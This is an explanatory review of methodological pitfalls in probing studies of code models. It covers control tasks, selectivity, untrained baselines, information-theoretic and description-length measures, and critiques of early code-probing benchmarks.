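# Threats to Validity in Probing Studies of Code Models

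## What a probing study of code measures and how its conclusion can fail

A code model is a neural network trained wholly or partly on source code. Nearly all current ones are transformers, the design behind large language models. They complete lines in an editor, write functions from a description and edit whole repositories. Anyone can check the code they produce, but their internal computation is harder to study, and probing is one of the standard methods for studying it. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a program, such as a variable's type or whether the code passes its tests, from the numbers the model computes while it processes that program. If the probe predicts well on programs outside its training data, researchers conclude that the model represents the property.

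A probing study can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct score. The probe may have learned the task on its own, or a keyword may have revealed the answer. Software engineering researchers call such problems threats to validity. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) defines validity as the degree to which one can trust the results of an empirical study, and a threat as a design decision or an uncontrolled outside factor that may impair it.

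### From source code to hidden states

Take two lines of Python:

```
if n > 0:
    total = n
```

Before the model can process this text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Here they are roughly `if`, `n`, `>`, `0`, `:`, `total`, `=` and `n`. (Many models also have tokens for line breaks and indentation, and a longer name such as `total_count` may fall into several pieces.) The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below, mixing in information from other tokens. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, write the step as

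H^ℓ = Transformer_ℓ(H^(ℓ−1)), with H^ℓ = [h_0^ℓ, …, h_n^ℓ].

The vector h_i^ℓ is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ. Most of the models in their study have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so the eight tokens above would give 96 hidden states, or about 74,000 numbers for two lines of code.

The two occurrences of `n` start from the same word but end up with different hidden states because the layers mix in context. The context a hidden state can contain depends on the model. In a model that predicts text from left to right, the hidden state of `if` cannot draw on the comparison after it, while that of the last token can draw on the whole snippet. A model trained to fill in masked words uses context from both directions. To probe for a property of an entire program, the researcher also has to choose which hidden states to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation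 of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes two common choices, the hidden state of the last token and the average over all tokens of the model's response.

### Labels from a syntax tree

A probe needs correct answers to train on, and for code a program can often supply them. A parser turns source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the parts of the code nest. Slightly simplified, the tree of the snippet looks like this:

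```
if_statement
├── if
├── comparison
│   ├── n
│   ├── >
│   └── 0
├── :
└── block
    └── assignment
        ├── total
        ├── =
        └── n
```

The inner nodes, such as `comparison`, are non-terminal nodes, which represent constructs and do not appear in the text. The leaves, or terminal nodes, are the tokens. A strict AST would leave out the colon, but keeping every token as a leaf gives each hidden state a place in the tree, so researchers can read labels from the tree. Two of these labels apply to single tokens: the tag of the token's parent node, and the token's depth, counted in steps down from the root.

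| Token | Node tag | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| `if` | if_statement | 1 |
| first `n` | comparison | 2 |
| `total` | assignment | 3 |
| second `n` | assignment | 3 |

Another label, distance, applies to pairs of tokens. It is the number of steps along the branches from one token to the other. The distance from `total` to `=` is 2. The colon and `total` are also neighbours in the text, but the distance between them is 4 because the path goes up to the root and back down through the block. Hernández López and colleagues use a related quantity, the height of the lowest node above both tokens. In the tree as drawn, that height is 1 for `total` and `=`, and 3 for the colon and `total`.

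Other properties need more than a parser. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) label a program's correctness by running the benchmark's test suite, assigning 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise. Nobody could label the snippet above correct or incorrect without knowing what `total` is for.

### Training the probe

With the labels in hand, the researcher freezes the model, so that its weights no longer change, runs many programs through it and stores the hidden states of one layer. Each hidden state gets its label. The researcher then fits the probe to these pairs. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, every possible tag k has its own weight vector w_k and a constant b_k. The probe computes the score

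s_k = w_k · h + b_k

for each tag and predicts the one with the highest score. For a numerical label such as depth, a regression takes the classifier's place. With ten tags and 768 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe has 7,690 adjustable numbers. A probe with further layers of its own has many more and can fit more complicated mappings from hidden states to labels. This is its capacity.

The last step is to test the probe on code it has not seen, and the result depends on how the researcher splits the data. Silva and colleagues record up to ten attempts by a coding agent at the same task, so they put all attempts at a task in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could predict an attempt's outcome by matching it to training attempts at the same task. Researchers usually also try several layers, so they need a third portion of data. Ribeiro and colleagues fit the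 probe on one part, choose the layer on a second and report accuracy on a third.

Probing resembles ordinary machine learning but has a different purpose. As *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, an ordinary classifier should perform as well as possible on real data, whereas a probe should measure how easily one can decode a property from a representation. A higher score is therefore not always better. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the result as a function of the probe, the model and the data used to train each, so a change in any of these can change the score. He gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which one cannot call high or low without a comparison.

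### Four claims behind one score

Belinkov also found that researchers had described good probe scores in terms of a representation's quality, readability or usability, often without defining these words. The conclusion of a probing study can be split into four claims. A property is *decodable* if a given kind of probe can predict it from hidden states on unseen examples. It is *learned* if that success comes from the model's training rather than from the probe or the raw input. It is *used* if its representation affects the model's own output. The finding is *general* if it holds for code, programming languages and models other than those tested. The test score alone is evidence only for decodability, and the other three claims need additional evidence.

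Suppose a probe assigns the tag `if_statement` to the token `if` and is right every time on held-out code. The tag is decodable, but a lookup table with one entry would do as well wherever `if` opens a statement, though it would fail on rarer uses such as the expression `a if b else c`. The token's vector already identifies the word before the first layer processes it, so the probe's score is no evidence that training taught the model any syntax.

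The token `n` has two different tags in the snippet, so the probe can't tag both occurrences correctly from the word alone, but it could still do so without any representation of the tree. The first `n` comes before `>` and the second after `=`, so if the hidden state contains a trace of the neighbouring symbol, the probe can get the tag from that. A cue that predicts the label without the property under study is called a shortcut. To find out how much of a score depends on the model's training, researchers compare it with scores on random labels (a control task) or on an untrained network (a random-model baseline).

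Now suppose the model really has learned depth, and a probe can decode from the last `n` that it sits three levels down. When the model writes a third line, it could use the depth to set the indentation, or it could copy the indentation of the line above. If it copies, the depth is learned and decodable but makes no difference to the output. A probe cannot distinguish the two cases, because its training never involves what the model does next. As Silva and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality." To tell the cases apart, someone has to change the hidden state and observe the output.

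A model that uses nesting depth when it writes Python may not use it when it writes Java. Java marks nesting with braces instead of indentation, as in `if (n > 0) { total = n; }`, and the model may track it there by other means or not at all. A probe trained on Python hidden states could then fail on Java ones. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) built their dataset around this question, with the same programs in both languages and names drawn at random for each. Training a probe on one set of code and testing it on another is called a transfer test.

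The four claims are not strictly ordered, though. A probe may transfer well to a second language even if the model uses the property in neither language, so a transfer test cannot replace a causal test. A model can also rely on a property that it stores in a form no linear probe can decode.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Software engineering papers usually group threats to validity under older headings. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) follows the 2012 guidelines by Wohlin and colleagues and uses four: construct, internal, external and conclusion validity. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2023) gives the most exact definitions.

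Researchers can't measure a concept like syntactic knowledge directly, so they measure an indicator, such as probe accuracy. Construct validity depends on how adequately they have defined the concept and how well the indicator represents it. When a study concludes that A caused B, internal validity concerns whether something other than A could have produced B. External validity is whether the findings hold beyond the study. Conclusion validity covers the statistics, such as whether a gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce.

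The claim that a property is general concerns external validity. The claims that it is learned and that it is used are both causal, the first about what training did to the hidden states and the second about what the hidden states do to the output, so they fall most naturally under internal validity. The claim that it is decodable, in the narrow sense, needs sound statistics and a clean split of the data. Construct validity matters once a researcher treats the score as evidence of something broader. Going from "the probe predicts node tags" to "the model understands syntax" assumes that node tags are a fair indicator of understanding, and the token `if` shows how badly that assumption can fail.

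Studies differ in how they classify or handle probe capacity, the most discussed problem in the field. *On the data requirements of probing* calls it a confounding factor, a term from internal validity, because a large probe may "learn the task" by itself. Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *DeepCodeProbe*, treat it as a threat to construct validity because their technique could give a distorted view of what models have learned. Hernández López and colleagues make it their first research question. Gorgone and Carcassi account for it in their metric, selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Silva and colleagues retrain their probes on shuffled labels and call this a sanity check.

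An overly powerful probe can reasonably be classed as a threat to either construct or internal validity, depending on the claim. If the claim is that accuracy measures what the model has learned, the probe threatens construct validity because it makes accuracy a poor measure of that. If the claim is that training made the property decodable, the probe threatens internal validity because it could be the cause instead. Papers also place other design choices under different headings. *CoHalLo* (2025) lists the probe's random starting values under internal validity. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) puts the extraction of hidden states there too, but treats correctness labels taken from test outcomes as a construct problem.

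Researchers in other fields also confuse the types of validity. Sjøberg and Bergersen reviewed the construct-validity passages of 83 articles on experiments with human participants and judged three-fifths of the segments to be about something else, most often internal validity. The heading under which a paper lists a threat is therefore a poor guide to which claim the threat weakens. It is safer to ask whether each threat would make the property less decodable, less clearly learned, less clearly used or less general.

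### What depends on the answer

Some researchers use probing to judge what models understand about programs. Majdinasab and colleagues argue that developers need to know what a model has learned from its training data before they can trust it in safety-critical software, and they see probing as a way to check whether its representations match expectations. For that purpose, a study must show that the model has learned the property and, ultimately, that it uses it. A probe score that comes from keywords would not help.

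Others want to use a probe as a monitor that runs alongside the model and flags problems. Ribeiro and colleagues hope probes can give early signs of correctness, which would help developers decide which generated programs to review first without running tests on every one. *CoHalLo* is a method for locating faulty, "hallucinated" passages in generated code, and Silva and colleagues suggest monitoring coding agents as future work. Outside code, *False Sense of Security* (2025) studies probes that flag malicious requests.

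When a probe is used as a monitor rather than to explain the model, a developer need not care whether the model uses the property, or even whether the probe relies on a shortcut, as long as the warnings are right. But the monitor will run on code that its designers did not collect, where a shortcut that held in the training data may fail. For monitoring, generality matters most, and accuracy on held-out code from the same dataset cannot establish it.

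## Telling the model's knowledge from the probe's own learning

The standard tests for an overly powerful probe come from research on English grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. This closely resembles tagging code tokens with their parent nodes, since most words nearly always take the same tag and only some, such as "love", depend on the rest of the sentence. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent rather than transformer layers, using labels from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus with 45 tags.

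Hewitt and Liang trained three probes on ELMo's first layer. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million, and the largest probe has two such layers. All three tagged about 97% of held-out words correctly. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of this accuracy a probe could achieve by memorising words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

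To build a control task, the researcher assigns each word type a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, regardless of context. In the Python snippet `if n > 0: total = n`, both occurrences of `n` would get the same arbitrary tag, although their real tags differ.

The model cannot have learned these tags because they did not exist when it was trained. The probe cannot infer one word's tag from the tags of others, so it has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise that word's tag. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on these tags, is much larger for the linear probe than for the MLPs.

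| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer raises accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and on the control tags by 21.6. The MLP's low selectivity shows that it could have memorised most of the real tags, though not that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help, though it was then the most popular way of restraining a probe. With dropout, the larger MLP's selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. It raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%.

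The choice is harder when the larger probe is also more accurate. In a second experiment, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, a task closer to recovering a syntax tree. The control task assigned each word type one of three parents, which were the word itself, the first word in the sentence and the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the extra accuracy as a sign that ELMo stores some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract. But the MLP may also have learned part of the task itself, and selectivity does not show how much of the 3.3-point gain came from each source.

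### Untrained networks as a baseline

A random-model baseline keeps the task but changes the model. Hewitt and Liang took ELMo's word vectors, which do not depend on context, and passed them through recurrent layers with untrained weights. Probes on this network did almost as well as probes on ELMo.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
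| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Training the recurrent layers raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and the MLP was slightly more accurate on the untrained layers than on ELMo's second layer. The layers rank differently by selectivity, because a linear probe could memorise control tags for 75.7% of words from the untrained layers but only 65.2% from ELMo's second layer, where words are harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer must get its accuracy from something other than word identity. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the control task shows which words a probe can recognise, not which cues it used for the real tags.

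Probes do well on untrained layers because even a random layer mixes traces of the neighbouring tokens into each hidden state, and a probe can learn to use them. Comparing a probe's score with chance is therefore far too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the hidden states of BERT, a transformer from 2018, still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance after all of BERT's weights were randomised. The paper proposes using the randomised network as the null hypothesis, so a finding counts only if it is stronger than what the same analysis yields on random weights.

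A probe's score is evidence that the model learned a property only if the probe does better on the trained model than on the untrained one. Even then, training may only have made individual tokens easier to recognise, without teaching the model the property. The AST-Probe study of code models included untrained baselines.

### What control accuracy measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks reward the wrong thing. The best possible "probe" for a control task needs no trained weights at all. It is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in the training data and, for a word it has never seen, guesses the commonest tag. If a share u of the test words is new and the commonest tag has a share m, its accuracy is

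accuracy = 1 − u(1 − m).

Suppose 10% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 30% of them. The table tags the other 90% correctly and gets 30% of the new words right by guessing that tag, so it scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.70 = 93%. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity therefore tends to favour one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question this preference, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. They add that a control task gives each word only one tag, which removes all ambiguity and makes the task unlike natural language.

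Their argument is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe than against reporting it. If the probe can memorise from its own training data that `while` opens a loop, its score cannot show whether the model knew it too, even though programmers do know this by heart. However, the formula shows a practical weakness of selectivity, which is that the ceiling on control accuracy depends on the dataset. Code models split rare names into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so few test tokens are entirely new. With 1% new tokens instead of 10%, the lookup table scores 99.3% on the control task, and a probe with 97% on the real task could have a selectivity as low as −2.3. Selectivities from datasets with different vocabularies are therefore not comparable.

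A later experiment undermined the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used GPT-2 to compare a linear probe and an MLP with a method that has no separate classifier. This method puts trainable vectors in front of the sentence, and GPT-2 itself predicts the tag. The paper then repeated every test on a GPT-2 with all its weights reset at random.

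| Method | Real tags, trained | Control tags, trained | Real tags, random | Control tags, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting looks like the worst of the three methods on one standard test and the best on the other. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). If control accuracy measured only what a probe can memorise, it would be the same on both networks, but on the random network it fell by 24 points for the MLP, 13 for the linear probe and 67 for prompting. As Li and colleagues conclude, control accuracy also depends on the representation, since a probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can recognise the word.

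Hewitt and Liang found the opposite, with words easier to memorise from the untrained layers than from ELMo. This is likely because their baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all the weights. They also trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time to memorise. Because "untrained" can describe different baselines, a study has to state which weights it randomised. A gap in selectivity between two models may also come from how easily a probe can tell their tokens apart. Reporting all four numbers, as Li and colleagues do, is safer than reporting only the difference.

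### Can a representation contain more syntax than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues also made a more basic objection, which would make the whole contest between strong and weak probes pointless. It starts from a definition. If "how much a representation encodes" about a property is to have a precise meaning, they argue, it should be the mutual information between the label T and the representation R,

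I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A probe's average error, measured in bits, is never below H(T | R), the uncertainty about T that remains given R. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower error gives a tighter bound. From this view, there is no reason to weaken a probe. The question of whether it read the structure from the representation or learned the task also has no answer, because the two are the same in terms of information.

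The argument then turns to the input S. The model computes R from S and from nothing else, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two inputs produce the same hidden states. In that case one could in principle recover the input from the hidden states, so nothing has been lost, and

I(T; R) = I(T; S).

BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much an English sentence reveals about its syntax, and it would give the same result for any other model whose hidden states preserve the sentence.

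Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate in eleven languages and compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's estimate was higher in only five languages. In Basque it was 0.06 bits lower, which the theory rules out because the word can be recovered from BERT's hidden state. They blame the limited training data. If so, they measured how much a certain probe could extract from a certain amount of data, and that can differ between models even when the information does not.

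### The sharper form of the objection for code

For English, the mutual information between text and label is at least unknown. People decide the tags, and a sentence can leave room for doubt. Code leaves no such room, because the grammar of the language determines the tree and a parser computes it from the text without error. Once the text is known, no uncertainty about the AST remains. So H(T | S) = 0 and I(T; S) = H(T), the largest value it can have. If the hidden states preserve the text, it follows that

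I(T; R) = H(T).

The hidden states of a model trained on a billion programs, one trained on recipes and one never trained at all each contain the complete AST. A probe that reconstructed the text from the hidden states and ran a parser on it would score 100% on all three. So one code model can "encode more syntax" than another only in the sense that a probe can extract the syntax more easily, not in the sense that the model contains more information about it.

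The argument holds only if hidden states preserve the text. Pimentel and colleagues thought this very likely, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for transformers that read from left to right. For almost every setting of the weights, two different inputs give different hidden states at the last token. The theorem covers randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from one layer's hidden states. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and collisions can occur in models with heavily rounded weights.

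The theorem is less informative about probes that read one token at a time. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state of `n` is the same in `if n:` and in `if n > 0:`, because the code differs only after `n`. But the parent node of `n` is the `if` statement in the first case and the comparison in the second, so no probe on that hidden state can predict the parent correctly in both cases, however powerful it is. The equality holds for the hidden states of the whole program, or for that of the last token.

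The same reasoning applies beyond syntax. In a statically typed language, a type checker computes types from the program text. If the test suite is fixed and the program runs deterministically, the text also determines whether the tests pass, so an untrained network that preserves the text "contains" both the types and the test results. Nobody would call that knowledge. Saying that a code model has learned a property should therefore mean that training made the property easier to extract, for a stated kind of probe and a stated amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading of probing but warn that ease of extraction is hard to define and involves more than the number of layers in the probe.

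### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered such a definition. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. The message is longer if the rule for predicting the labels is harder to learn or leaves more errors to correct.

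Their simpler version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no probe yet, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible tags. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, with t_S = n, the total is

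L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}}).

Here x stands for hidden states, y for labels, and p_i for the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i labels assigns to the correct labels of the next block. A label takes one bit to encode if the probe assigned it a probability of one half.

In an invented example, a probe learns to label 800 tokens with eight possible tags, so an uncompressed label takes 3 bits. The probe learns the real tags faster than the control tags but ends up equally good at both.

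| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost, real tags | Cost, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no labels | 100 × 3 = 300 bits | 100 × 3 = 300 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 2.5 = 250 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.5 = 100 bits | 200 × 1.5 = 300 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 400 × 0.25 = 100 bits | 400 × 0.25 = 100 bits |
| Total | | 600 bits | 950 bits |

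The final probes predict equally well, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference. The description lengths differ by 350 bits because the control tags took more data to learn. A second version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights in the description length and prunes unnecessary weights.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the two-layer MLP. On ELMo's word vectors, below the recurrent layers, the probe was more accurate on control tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Yet the online code needed 302 kilobits for the control tags and only 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was sometimes higher on the real tags and sometimes on the control tags, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. It stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the code for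 the control tags ranged from 275 to 438. Code length therefore ranks the two tasks consistently, but the size of the gap still depends on the probe.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy on ELMo's first layer fell from 97.8% to 95.7% when Voita and Titov randomised the weights above the word vectors, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the online code grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits. The untrained layers were still better than the bare word vectors, which needed 462 kilobits for part-of-speech tags, so context gives some benefit even without training. The online and variational codes sometimes ranked the trained and random layers differently. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly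 shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one, while the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

Alice and Bob must agree on a kind of probe and a way of training it before they start, so description length measures only how easily that probe learns the labels. It also depends on the block sizes. Voita and Titov sent the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which also uses description length, first trains its probe on 10% of the data. If that tenth is sent uncompressed, the code cannot shrink by more than a factor of 10, whereas Voita and Titov measured factors above 50. A short code also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a keyword that reveals the label makes the labels very easy to learn and shortens the code further.

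### Do linear probes settle the matter?

Many researchers avoid these difficulties, with good reason, by using only linear probes. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear and bilinear probes were the most selective and needed no hyperparameter tuning. A property that a linear probe can extract is also in a form that later layers could use easily.

Hewitt and Liang also found that their MLP often took "Systems" in a company name for a plural proper noun, possibly because it combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names that ELMo keeps separate. The linear probe made this error less often. Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same data. They argued that because the MLP made fewer errors overall, anyone relying on the linear probe would misjudge the model more often. The MLP is better for estimating what any probe could extract, while a linear probe is a safer guide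 to how the model arranges the information, though only to the part arranged linearly.

Linear probes can still memorise, however. In Hewitt and Liang's test, the linear probe learned random tags for 71.2% of the words, and it tagged 96.3% of words correctly from untrained layers. Memorising may be even easier with code. Python has 35 keywords and a few dozen operators and punctuation marks, and each has a single vector at the embedding layer. A linear classifier can almost always assign any labels to around a hundred vectors of 768 numbers. A linear probe can thus memorise a tag for every keyword and bracket, and such tokens make up much of any program.

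When a linear probe fails, the model may not encode the property in any easily extracted form, or it may encode it non-linearly. Training a small MLP probe as well helps to tell these apart. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so for small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking brackets. On a measure of depth, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so linearity did not cause the low score. However, an MLP can have lower selectivity than a linear probe because it is better at memorising control tags. For part-of-speech tags on ELMo's first layer, the MLP's selectivity is 21.5 points lower for this reason, although the two probes are equally accurate on the real task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore goes too far when it reads lower MLP selectivity as a sign that the MLP has picked up spurious correlations.

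### Controls in recent work

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task baselines, using the least expressive probe that suffices, comparing against random representations, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. They advise caution when only an MLP succeeds, and they list inferring from low accuracy that a property is absent as an improper use of probing. However, they read too much into high selectivity, which they take as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Li and colleagues showed that high selectivity can also reflect tokens that are hard to recognise.

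Newer studies tend to design the control around the cue that a probe could exploit in their data. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed hidden states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success rates vary with the position of the state, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

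Random labels test different things depending on what they remain tied to. *Refit the Probe* shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a probe could learn only what is typical of each position. On the bracket task, the control probes stayed at that baseline of about 24%, while the real ones reached 100%. This is a good check for overfitting and for leaks between training and test data, but it cannot show how well a probe memorises tokens, because no token keeps its label. A study that only shuffles labels has therefore not run a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, even if it reports the difference as selectivity.

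*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the random-label control to regression on numerical labels such as depth. It draws one random target for each word or short word sequence, averages the scores over several seeds, and subtracts that average from the score on the real labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark. It uses random labels too, but to test for shortcuts it also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. That classifier uses no hidden states, so its performance measures how well the two sets can be separated without the model.

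In code, the most obvious cue a probe can learn from is the token itself, and TypeProbe's control assigns each token a fixed random label. Other cues, such as position in the file, program length, or the programming task a solution belongs to, need their own controls. Even a well-matched control doesn't show what the probe itself adds when it turns a model's record of a program into a statement about the program's meaning, which is why the Karel experiment gave its probe alternative semantics to learn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about baselines. Randomising all the weights is one option, but resetting a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint tests a different explanation for the score.

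## The first test suites: labels that need little knowledge of code

Two years after control tasks were introduced, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) published *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, which they later called the first dedicated probing study of code models. They compared their probes' results with chance and with results from BERT, a 2018 transformer trained on English text. Despite that training, BERT came close to the code models on most of the Java tasks and beat all of them on one.

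Karmakar and Robbes built four tasks from Java methods and trained linear probes on every layer of four models. Each task had 10,000 samples, divided evenly among its labels. CodeBERT and the smaller CodeBERTa were trained on code in six languages and its documentation. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on data flow, the record of where each variable gets its value.

For code length, the probe had to choose among five ranges of token counts. AST tagging was similar to the node-tag example from the start, with 20 possible tags. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a method. For invalid types, the probe had to detect whether a snippet contained a misspelled type name. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

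| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 20.00 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| AST node tags | 5.00 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10.00 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Invalid types | 50.00 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

BERT was best on length and second on both node tags and complexity. GraphCodeBERT, whose training used the most program structure, came last on node tags.

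### Two explanations for BERT's scores

Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT knew much about code. They thought it more likely that the code models had learned less than expected, and they called for better training methods. Limited learning would explain why the code models were not further ahead of BERT, but not why BERT predicted node tags with 89.90% accuracy when guessing gives 5%. Even a model trained on English must give the probe some information that predicts the tag, and the obvious candidate is the token itself.

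The task made that cue easy to use. Karmakar and Robbes describe the predictions as "based on a single code token", so a probe has little syntax to work with and could rely largely on a lookup table. Balancing the classes lowers chance accuracy to 5% but does not prevent such a lookup. Token tagging nevertheless remained popular, and *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn* (2022) used it as one of two syntax tasks for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

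The complexity label can also be worked out by counting keywords. In ordinary structured code, cyclomatic complexity is one more than the number of decision points, such as `if` and `while`, so finding it doesn't require knowing the order in which statements run. The probes scored only 41 to 47%, so they were not getting an accurate count, but we cannot tell from these scores whether they used a rough count, the length of the method or its control flow.

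BERT is a useful baseline for measuring how much training on code adds to training on English, but measuring how much any training adds requires an untrained network. The study also did not measure selectivity, although *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had already used it to check that probes were not memorising word types. Karmakar and Robbes found it somewhat reassuring that BERT's accuracy was fairly even across layers, while the code models had better and worse layers for particular properties. But a probe that mainly recognises words would also be expected to have similar accuracy across layers, since every layer can retain some information about the input word.

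### Type errors that are spelling errors

Karmakar and Robbes counted invalid type detection as their semantic task, meaning that it should test what the code means and not only how it looks. To create the invalid samples, they swapped neighbouring letters in the names of primitive types, Java's built-in types for numbers, characters and truth values. Compare the result with a real type error:

```
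flaot x = 1.5f;
int n = "three";
```

The first line contains a typo. In the second line, every word is spelled correctly, but the program assigns text to a variable that holds whole numbers. Rejecting the second line requires knowing the types of both sides of the assignment, and none of the invalid samples required this knowledge.

A spelling detector would therefore pass the test. Java has eight primitive types, and swapping two neighbouring letters in their names can produce only 29 misspellings, so a text search for those strings would find almost every invalid sample. The tokenizer probably makes the misspellings even easier to detect, because a common word such as `float` tends to be a single token while `flaot` breaks into unusual pieces. BERT's 86.85% is also less surprising because "short", "long", "double" and "float" are English words.

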